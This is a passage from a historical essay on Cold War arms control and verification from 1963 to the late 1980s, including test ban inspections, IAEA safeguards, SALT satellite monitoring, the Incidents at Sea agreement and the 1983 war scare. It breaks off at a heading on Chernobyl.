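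Dean was defending his reputation and wrote more than three months after the meeting, but he probably did not invent the figures, because Kennedy had already given the same ones in December. The vague word "small" may have caused the misunderstanding. If Khrushchev sincerely thought he had met the American demand, Kennedy's reply must have looked like an attempt to raise it.

By April the West had come down to seven inspections a year. Kennedy and Macmillan (1963), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, told Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". According to the National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on how to run the inspections. The treaty failed with the two sides only two to four inspections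 a year apart.

But the numbers came from different ideas of what inspections were for. The Americans wanted a sample large enough to deter cheating. Dean added that a small quota would be worth even less than it appeared, because with two or three inspections a year the inspecting side would always want to keep one in reserve, and after it had used the first there would be a great argument about the rest. Khrushchev saw no technical purpose in inspections, and on 7 January he told Kennedy that he was offering them solely to get an agreement. Who chose the sites and what inspectors could do there also mattered. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and thought the details would then be easy, whereas Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted to settle most of the details before the number.

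Spying was also a serious concern. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". British ministers had the same worry about their empty stores between the wars. Kennedy promised not to use inspections to gather other kinds of intelligence, but the suspicion had some basis. In 1959 Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Kennedy could concede little, because the Joint Chiefs doubted that anyone could verify an underground ban, and their opposition could have led the Senate to reject a treaty.

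The crisis seems to have revived the Soviet offer of inspections, but it did not increase the number offered. The reductions in the American demand are harder to attribute to the crisis, since Dean explained the fall to eight or ten inspections by citing better detection and the August 1962 draft treaty. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer, which left the two sides further from admitting inspectors than they had been in 1960.

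### A treaty that needed no inspectors

Negotiators resolved the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Kennedy and Macmillan had offered in April to send senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev eventually accepted. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the leaders, had made a second trip to see Khrushchev that spring. Kuznick credits him in *Peace For All Time* with helping to break the deadlock.

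On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced the talks in a speech at American University in Washington. He called for an easing of the Cold War and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. He responded on 2 July that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, because it would avoid the question of inspections, as the Arms Control Association explains. Until late spring he had rejected this kind of treaty out of hand.

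The negotiators met in Moscow in mid-July. Averell Harriman, the chief American delegate, brought three tons of equipment for the hotline, according to Time's *Cold War*. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, kept the talks on the test ban. The negotiators agreed on a text before the end of the month, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

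They could finish so quickly because the treaty did not cover underground tests. Only those tests had called for inspectors, and negotiators had been working on the inspection problem since 1958. This solution also predated the crisis. Buchleiter describes how the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, created in 1961, helped work out a limited ban that needed no on-site inspection. The agency's director discussed its work with senators in September 1962, a few weeks after the West had proposed such a ban.

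The treaty restricted where the superpowers tested more than how much they tested. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that the United States kept testing underground and improved its own monitoring, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, argued that it might increase the American lead because the United States was better at underground testing. Critics also noticed the treaty's limits. The New York Review of Books (1970) called disarmament negotiations "a theater of delusion" and the treaty their outstanding example.

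Monitoring from a distance could catch small breaches. Some Soviet underground tests leaked radioactive material, and American officials recorded these as "technical violations". Under what officials called a "gentlemen's agreement", both superpowers avoided public criticism over possible breaches, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

### Why a treaty came in 1963

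The first of two arguments that the missile crisis led to the treaty is that the leaders had frightened themselves. Khrushchev told Cousins that he had asked his military advisers whether standing firm would kill five hundred million people, and that they had looked at him as if he were mad or a traitor. *Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy* (1962), dated 30 December, called for energetic efforts to solve problems that might cause new crises. Governments often say such things in New Year greetings, but the message is consistent with Khrushchev's longer letter of 19 December.

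In the other version, Khrushchev had lost and needed something to show for the withdrawal from Cuba. *The improbable triumvirate Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John* (Cousins, 1971) recounts Cousins's conversation in December 1962 with the playwright Alexander Korneitchuk, a friend of Khrushchev. Korneitchuk said some people in Moscow were waiting to see whether the withdrawal would bring real agreements with the United States before judging it a success. Cousins published this account nine years later, but Korneitchuk had no obvious reason to tell an American visitor that his friend was under pressure.

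The delay between the crisis and the test ban is a difficulty for both versions. In the winter after the crisis, when its influence should have been strongest, the two governments tried to agree on a complete ban and failed. Khrushchev had rejected a limited ban in August 1962, then accepted it in July 1963. By then the crisis had been over for eight months, and other things had changed.

Khrushchev's quarrel with China was getting worse. The Chinese government was determined to build a bomb and saw the test ban talks as directed against it. Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy at almost the same time as Harriman was negotiating there. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate China as the country that would not cooperate. The quarrel explains Khrushchev's agreement to the treaty in the summer of 1963 better than the missile crisis does. Still, the two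 causes are hard to separate, because Chinese leaders had attacked Khrushchev for retreating over Cuba.

Kennedy was also worried about China's nuclear programme, and feared a world in which 15 to 25 countries had nuclear weapons. His advisers considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest when Harriman raised the subject. Fear of proliferation explains why Kennedy wanted a treaty, but he had already wanted one before October 1962.

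*What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg in putting West Germany at the centre of its explanation for the test ban. Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb, and the treaty would make it much harder for a country without nuclear weapons to develop them. In return, the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. On this account, Cuba mattered because the defeat persuaded Khrushchev to stop using confrontation to get his way over Germany. The explanation has the advantage of connecting the crisis to a specific change in Soviet policy. However, the bargain was implicit, so historians have to infer it from the leaders' exchanges, and the treaty doesn't mention Germany.

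Concern about fallout best explains the form of the treaty. The superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes the signatories' declaration that they wanted to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". Leaders had felt this pressure for years. In May 1954, two months after the Castle Bravo test, Eisenhower told his advisers that everybody seemed to think "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The campaign against fallout made a ban on atmospheric tests popular and helped it through the Senate. But the campaign had been running for most of a decade, so it does not explain why the superpowers signed when they did.

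The evidence suggests that the missile crisis partly explains when the treaty was signed. It made Khrushchev more interested in an agreement with Kennedy, and it probably made both men willing to try again after the winter's failure. Western negotiators had already put forward the text in August 1962, before the crisis, and the crisis did not settle how to verify a ban on underground tests. A limited ban might well have come without it, since fallout and the quarrel with China were also pushing Khrushchev towards one, but there is little reason to think he would have signed it as early as August 1963.

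## 1964 to 1979: safeguards, satellites and rules for warships

The United States and the Soviet Union signed more arms control agreements between 1964 and 1979 than in all the earlier years of the Cold War. One of them, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, had no inspectors. The two countries had only one acute confrontation during these years, in October 1973. If rivals agreed only after a scare, we would expect few agreements from this period.

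American-Soviet relations were often bad. Moscow froze most of its dealings with Washington in 1965 because of the American bombing of North Vietnam. But Soviet leaders made exceptions when they badly wanted an agreement, according to a history by the State Department's Office of the Historian. One exception was the Outer Space Treaty of January 1967, which the American ambassador thought they pursued because they could not afford an arms race in space.

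The Six-Day War in the Middle East brought the leaders together that June, when President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson pressed for arms talks, but Kosygin wanted to deal with the Middle East and Vietnam first. The meeting was friendly but produced no agreement.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came from Ireland. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the subject at the United Nations in 1958. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for an agreement in which states with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand over control of them and all other states would promise not to make or acquire any.

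China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The test broke no promise and brought nobody close to war. It alarmed Washington as an example to other countries, because the CIA had considered China barely able to feed itself. According to Cameron, a committee led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, warned that if countries such as India built the bomb, West Germany could hardly be expected to hold back.

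The main obstacle to a treaty was an American plan for a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, which would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. In the second half of 1966, both superpowers made concessions. The United States quietly let the plan lapse and offered West Germany a permanent seat on a NATO committee for nuclear planning. The Soviet Union stopped demanding wording that would have prevented allied troops from training with American nuclear weapons. Cameron attributes the compromise to further Chinese tests and new evidence that India might follow. China's first test therefore contributed to specific concessions two years later, although it was not the source of the idea for the treaty.

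Inspection was a separate problem. The superpowers' joint draft of August 1967 left the article on safeguards blank. Members of the European Community already had their own nuclear inspectorate, and West Germany worried that international inspectors would learn its industry's secrets. The draft of January 1968 solved the problem by letting states make safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

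Earlier safeguards had covered particular projects. The new ones, which an IAEA committee designed in 1970 and 1971, were "comprehensive": a state without nuclear weapons had to declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and let inspectors check the accounts. For each part of a plant, they calculate

M = (B + R − S) − E

where B is the stock at the beginning of the period, R is what the plant received, S is what it shipped out, and E is the stock that they find at the end. M is the "material unaccounted for". A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35 should have 105. If it has 104, one kilogram is missing.

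A missing kilogram of plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be wrong. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that handles 1,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 percent comes to 10 kilograms, so accounting alone could miss a bomb's worth. Inspectors therefore also need seals and cameras, and they compare the plant's layout with its declared design.

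Routine inspections covered only agreed points within each plant, partly because West Germany and Japan wanted to protect commercial secrets. Governments did little about undeclared plants until after 1991. Baker still sees the change as a large expansion, from checking research reactors to checking every nuclear facility in a country. The states that kept their nuclear weapons did not have to admit inspectors, and India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

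Comprehensive safeguards are strong evidence that governments can agree to inspectors without a disaster happening first. They are weaker evidence that rivals can agree to inspect each other, because the two superpowers had again designed a system mainly for inspecting other countries.

### Satellites and the missile agreements

In August 1960, less than four months after the Soviet Union shot down the U-2, the United States recovered its first film from a reconnaissance satellite. The Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites within two years. By the late 1960s each side could count the other's missile silos, which were large, fixed and slow to build.

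In December 1966, Johnson proposed what became the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Garthoff, a diplomat who took part in the negotiations, writes in *SALT Treaties* that Moscow delayed its answer until May 1968, when it could expect to match the American missile force soon. On 20 August, Kosygin suggested opening the talks in Geneva on 30 September. The White House planned to announce a summit the next day, but that night Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia.

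The talks did not begin until November 1969. They would probably have begun under Johnson if the invasion had not happened, but the invasion was not the only cause of the delay. Johnson soon tried to revive the summit, and the Soviet government was willing. By then Richard Nixon had won the presidential election, and he let Moscow know that he objected. His administration then took most of a year to review its policy.

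In July 1969 the new administration created a Verification Panel to judge whether the United States could monitor Soviet compliance with an agreement. The panel met nearly fifty times during the SALT negotiations, according to the Office of the Historian, and became the main forum for their technical questions.

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 launchers at each. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea. Garthoff gives the totals as 2,348 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States.

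Negotiators had chosen limits that satellites could check. They limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could count silos but not spare missiles stored in warehouses. The ABM Treaty also banned mobile defences, which would have been harder to count. During the talks the Soviet Union added about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department account. The account also describes intensive research into verifying an agreement without entering the other side's territory.

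Both agreements protected the satellites. Each party to the ABM Treaty promised "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other", according to the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. Blinding or shooting down a satellite that was checking compliance would break the treaty. The SALT I text published by the Federation of American Scientists bans deliberate concealment but exempts existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could keep doing so. A joint commission handled suspicions and ambiguities. Khrushchev had refused to allow photography from aircraft in 1955, but the Soviet Union had now promised not to obstruct much the same photography from orbit.

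The satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The United States was developing missiles whose warheads could each strike a different target, and it completed its most important tests while SALT was delayed. Garthoff blames the delay for the lack of any limit on these weapons. He may be right, since a ban on testing would have been much easier to check than a ban on missiles already in their silos. But in 1970 the Americans proposed a ban that required on-site inspections, which Moscow would not accept, and the Soviet counterproposal allowed testing to continue. The two sides might have reached the same disagreement even if the talks had started earlier.

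SALT II, signed in June 1979, dealt with the problem without inspectors. It counted a missile as carrying multiple warheads if its type had been tested with them, and each side could observe the other's tests from a distance. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended any chance that the Senate would approve the treaty, although both countries broadly kept to its limits.

No near-miss explains the 1972 agreements. Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert in October 1969, hoping to make Moscow help end the Vietnam War, but Cameron finds that this and other pressure achieved little. He gives more weight to opposition at home. Nixon's missile defence programme survived in the Senate by one vote in August 1969, and by late 1970 he needed a foreign policy success. Brezhnev's government wanted recognition as an equal. Both leaders therefore had political reasons to want a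 deal, and better satellites made it possible to check one.

### Collisions at sea

The two navies had more direct experience of near-misses. Soviet ships followed American aircraft carriers, and American destroyers tried to block them by "shouldering", which meant steering into a ship to make it turn away. On 10 May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker and a Soviet destroyer scraped against each other in the Sea of Japan, and the next day Walker hit a second Soviet ship.

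Each government blamed the other. Streifer and Sabitov (2020) show in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* that the US Navy misnamed the first Soviet ship, which was the Veskii. Its captain later recalled that he had to come within 200 to 300 metres of a new American escort to photograph it, while Walker manoeuvred to keep him away. US Senator John Tower wanted the Pentagon to review its plans for using force.

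The United States proposed talks in March 1968, ten months after the collisions. That May a Soviet bomber crashed after several low passes near the carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. But the Soviet Union didn't accept the invitation until November 1970, so it is hard to attribute its decision to any one accident. By then the Soviet navy had grown greatly and had held an exercise with more than 200 ships, so its officers were meeting Americans at sea more often. Soviet leaders apparently feared that an inexperienced captain might cause a serious incident.

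The first round of talks, in October 1971, produced a provisional understanding. In a White House memo, *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, Sonnenfeldt (1971) reported that Moscow would not give final approval unless a second round dealt with encounters between aircraft. He favoured continuing the talks as long as the American position protected the navy's operations and intelligence gathering. The summit planned for Moscow gave both sides a deadline. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute recounts that Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, was confident of a deal because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits".

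US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972. Five years earlier, Gorshkov had told a Soviet newspaper that the US destroyer Walker hit his ships on purpose.

The agreement required captains to stay well clear of the other side's ships and formations. They could still follow and watch them, but without endangering or embarrassing them. They could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots had to take care near ships and aircraft and could not perform aerobatics over ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. In 1973 the two countries extended the ban on simulated attacks to each other's civilian ships.

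A ship's crew could see for themselves when another ship came too close, so no inspector was necessary. Deciding what to do about it was harder. The navies passed complaints through their attachés in Washington and Moscow, and their admirals met privately once a year to discuss them.

*Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the first meeting, in May 1973. Vice Admiral Weinel told his American delegation to be completely honest and to take no interest in secrets. An airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and when its leader complained, Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. The Soviet admiral spent the rest of the visit telling people what an honest man Weinel was.

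Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. But Zhang, a Chinese historian, argues that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. Both can be true, since the agreement was meant to stop collisions and the navies went on competing.

The Incidents at Sea agreement also survived much worse relations. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly harassing the landing ship Harlan County. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting existed to deal with such complaints, and the delegation went to Moscow. Its hosts kept pointing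 out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan, and the delegation skipped the more lavish entertainment.

Confidentiality helped the agreement last. At one review, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished, which would have been much harder to do in public. The Soviet navy also valued its direct relationship with the American one, because the other Soviet services had nothing like it. In 1985, the Americans delayed the review by six months after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, but the meetings resumed. The two navies were still holding them in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

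### The 1971 agreements on nuclear accidents

The SALT delegations also produced two agreements about accidental war, both signed on 30 September 1971. Under the first, each side must immediately tell the other about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. It must do the same if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or interference that could create such a risk. Each side must also give notice before launching a missile beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

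These rules looked sensible after American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, spreading plutonium both times. But the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* traces the agreement to working groups within SALT and does not attribute it to any particular accident. The crashes may have influenced the negotiators, but the evidence for their influence is much weaker than the evidence for that of the collisions at sea.

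The second agreement improved the hotline by adding two satellite circuits and several terminals in each country, as *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* explains. A farmer cutting a cable could no longer disable the main link. Neither agreement gave either government a way to check what the other told it.

### The war alert of 1973 and India's test

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. On the night of 24 October, with Israeli forces surrounding an Egyptian army, Brezhnev warned Nixon that the Soviet Union might send troops on its own if the United States would not join it in enforcing a ceasefire. American officials responded by raising the alert level of their forces around the world. The Soviet Union did not send the troops, and the danger soon passed.

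Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them and partly credits the Incidents at Sea Agreement, though both navies also had strong reasons to be careful. The alert did not lead to a new verification system. Brezhnev and the new American president, Gerald Ford, agreed on the outline of SALT II in November 1974, but those talks had begun before the war and took almost five more years to finish.

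India's nuclear test had a clearer effect. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device it called peaceful, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Canada thought the test violated its terms for supplying the reactor. Seven supplier countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London the following year. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the IAEA published their guidelines in 1978.

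The suppliers agreed to require safeguards on the equipment and material they exported, and to be cautious about selling plants that could make bomb material. The test accelerated and widened work already under way. Since 1971, another committee, working under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been writing a list of exports that should require safeguards. The new group brought in France, which had not joined the treaty. Planned sales of sensitive plants to Brazil and Pakistan added to the pressure on suppliers.

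### Observers for underground explosions

On 3 July 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons. The 1963 treaty had not covered underground tests. India had tested its nuclear device less than seven weeks before the signing, but the superpowers had begun discussing a limit earlier that spring, before India's test.

Each side would use its own seismometers to check the limit. The treaty required the two countries to exchange information about the geology of their test sites and the yields of two past explosions in each distinct testing area. An error in converting seismic readings into yields had misled American scientists after 1958, and this information would help correct it.

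The treaty did not cover peaceful explosions, which Soviet engineers used for jobs such as digging reservoirs and stimulating oil wells. A government could have called a large weapons test an engineering project, so the two sides spent another eighteen months negotiating the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed in May 1976. It kept the 150-kiloton limit for any single explosion but allowed groups of explosions with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons.

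Groups of explosions were hard to monitor from a distance. If several bombs go off almost together, a faraway seismometer may record one large signal, and nobody can tell whether any single bomb was over the limit. The treaty therefore gave the other side the right to send observers whenever a group's planned total exceeded 150 kilotons. The observers could bring instruments to measure the explosions on site and, for larger groups, could also set up a local network of seismometers.

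The Soviet Union had agreed to admit American observers to nuclear explosions on its territory, which it had refused to do in a workable form throughout the test ban talks of 1958 to 1963. No crisis had forced it to agree. The concession was narrow because the host could avoid the visits by not setting off large groups of explosions, and the observers would see an engineering site instead of a weapons test. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990.

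## 1979 to 1991: false alarms, the 1983 war scare and the INF inspections

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported several nuclear attacks. In December 1987 the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which let each of them send inspectors to the other's missile bases for the first time. The scares did not clearly lead to the inspections. The governments kept the worst scares secret, and the missile talks broke down when tension was at its highest.

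### False alarms, 1979 to 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had been testing software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

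The same false picture of 1,400 missiles appeared at the headquarters of the American bomber force and in the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Satellites and radars had detected no launches, so officers soon called off the alert. In a well-known story, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone at three in the morning that an attack was under way, and was a minute from waking Carter when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. Notes by William Odom, the assistant who telephoned him, cast doubt on this story, and Brzezinski may have confused two different alarms.

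American newspapers reported the alarm within days. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". Pentagon officials drafted a reply that called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", which a State Department adviser, Marshall Shulman, thought gratuitously insulting. Moscow called the reply unsatisfactory. Both leaders knew about the near-miss, but it led to a quarrel instead of a negotiation. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan six weeks later.

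A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the next false alarms. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages reporting that "000" missiles were in flight. On 3 June 1980 the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, and on 6 June they sent another false warning. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, records that some crews started their engines again.

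Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told Carter he considered the situation "very serious". He also warned that an unrelated fault might cause another false alert, but argued that the people reading the data would prevent a disaster. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks Brown was too optimistic, because officers might have been more inclined to believe the same false alert during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The Air Force built a separate site for testing software, which reduced one danger without any agreement with Moscow.

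On the night of September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, looked for visual confirmation, found none and reported a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight glinting off cloud tops as missiles, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*.

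The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) disputes the assumption behind Petrov's popular reputation, that Moscow would have launched its missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a slower procedure. Once officers had confirmed an alarm, the political and military leaders would have held a conference call. They could then have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving the order itself.

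According to a CIA report published by the National Security Archive (2025), Soviet doctrine strongly favoured striking first, which is a more alarming picture than Podvig's. Neither account is certain, because the CIA relied on military writings about how a war should go, and Podvig relied on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Even if Podvig is right, the alarm was dangerous, since it could have started that chain of decisions in a very tense month.

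Petrov's false alarm could not have helped persuade the public or any American official to support arms control, because the story did not leave the Soviet military until the 1990s. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* reports that the episode embarrassed Petrov's superiors and damaged his career.

### Able Archer and the dispute about it

Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. American intelligence concluded by the next day that the Soviets probably had not known it was a civilian aircraft, but President Reagan used the attack to condemn the Soviet system and to win votes in Congress for new weapons. On 29 September Yuri Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev, declared that recent events had "completely" dispelled any illusion that American policy might improve.

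The shooting did lead to some practical changes. The Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, decided that November not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed across the border. In 1985 the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States agreed to connect their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific, an issue on which all three governments wanted the same thing.

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters across Western Europe rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. It was a command post exercise, so staff practised making decisions and sending messages without moving large numbers of troops. NATO held the exercise every year, but this time it used new message formats and simulated a rise through every level of alert.

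Soviet intelligence had been watching for a surprise attack since 1981 under a project called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Andropov told KGB officers in a speech that year that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). RYaN's possible warning signs included unusually full car parks at government offices, large blood drives and museums evacuating their collections.

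The claim that Able Archer nearly started a war comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said that on 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters sent its stations an urgent message in which it mistakenly said that American forces had gone on alert. Headquarters gave several possible explanations, including that the countdown to a nuclear attack had begun.

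American intelligence also learned that a Soviet air army in Europe had ordered an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against a matching American alert. He came to believe that such an alert could have led to disaster, and said so in a memo when he retired in January 1989. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group outside the intelligence agencies, then reviewed the episode and interviewed more than 75 people.

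In its February 1990 review, which the National Security Archive (2015) obtained, the board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets. Nate Jones, who worked on the documents at the Archive, argues that Moscow feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack. Several of the exercise's new features matched signs that Soviet intelligence had told its officers to look for. A Soviet military journal wrote in February 1984 that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for aggression.

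In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles draws on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records and reaches the opposite conclusion. East German officers had an accurate outline of the exercise beforehand, and noted that its script did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business. RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and its managers did not settle the list of 292 warning signs until 1986. If the Soviets had expected a real nuclear strike, they would probably have stayed on alert, but the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to simulated nuclear strikes.

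Miles also points out that nobody has found the message Gordievsky described. He thinks Gordievsky misread a routine report of rumours, since KGB stations had to pass on alarming information even when their officers doubted it. In his view, the board showed that some Americans believed the Soviets were frightened, but not that the Soviets actually were.

In *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer takes a middle position. He thinks the Soviet fear of attack in the early 1980s was real, but that Able Archer made a stronger impression on the White House than on the Kremlin.

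There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering an attack. Many Soviet files remain closed, and retired generals may not like to admit they panicked, but a decision of that size should have left some trace in the records of the Soviet Union's allies. The air force alert is harder to dismiss. If Perroots had answered it with an alert of his own, officers on both sides might have blundered into a clash whatever the Politburo believed. In its reply to his memo, the CIA conceded that an American alert could have had "serious escalatory consequences".

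Whichever side is right, very few people knew enough to learn from the scare. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was then in the Politburo and later made the main Soviet concessions, said that Able Archer never came to the Politburo's attention. The public first read about the scare in 1988, after the two countries had signed the INF Treaty.

On 23 November 1983, twelve days after the exercise, the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks in Geneva. The publicly stated reason was that the first new American missiles had begun to arrive in Western Europe. NATO had threatened this deployment in 1979 in response to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that could hit any European capital. In December the Soviet Union also suspended the talks on long-range missiles. Both sets of talks remained suspended for more than a year.

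### Reagan's change of tone

On 16 January 1984, Reagan gave a speech calling for dialogue with Moscow, in which he imagined an American couple and a Soviet couple sheltering from the rain together. Ten months earlier he had called the Soviet Union an evil empire. The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal*, dates his change of policy to this period and attributes it partly to Able Archer.

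Reagan's diary gives this some support. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no such intention. He later wrote that perhaps they were "scared of us" and that he wanted to explore this with them face to face. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, remembered it differently, writing in a 1988 memo that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either pretending to be afraid or paranoid in ways that America could not let bother it. The diary deserves more weight because Reagan wrote it at the time, but the November entry does not mention Able Archer.

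Reagan also had other reasons to change his tone. On 10 October he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had publicly urged a more accommodating policy on 29 September. According to Benjamin Fischer, she used reports of Soviet fears to influence Reagan. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, had been pressing for talks since early 1983, and an election was coming. The war scare probably strengthened an inclination Reagan already had. His new tone made it easier to reopen negotiations in March 1985, but did not get any inspectors into the Soviet Union.

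### A better hotline and the risk reduction centres

The United States had proposed an improved hotline in May 1983, before the airliner was shot down and before Able Archer. In July 1984 the two governments agreed to add fax machines, which could send maps and drawings as well as text. They reached this agreement while the missile talks were suspended, which shows that improving a communication link was much easier than agreeing on inspection.

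Senator Sam Nunn worried that a terrorist group or a third country might set off a nuclear weapon and lead each superpower to blame the other. In November 1983, a working group led by Nunn and Senator John Warner proposed two centres, in Washington and Moscow, where staff would exchange information around the clock about suspicious events. The Senate endorsed the proposal the following June. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were public by then and may have helped prompt the proposal, but Able Archer could not have, because the senators finished their report in the month it took place.

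Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at their first summit, in November 1985, to have experts study the centres, and their foreign ministers signed an agreement on 15 September 1987. The agreement was more modest than the senators' plan because American officials did not want a new office to come between the leaders in a crisis or give away intelligence. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchanged routine notices, such as warnings of missile launches, while the hotline remained the channel for emergencies. They opened in 1988 and soon had much more to do, because the INF Treaty required the two sides to notify each other about every movement of the missiles it banned.

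### Chernobyl

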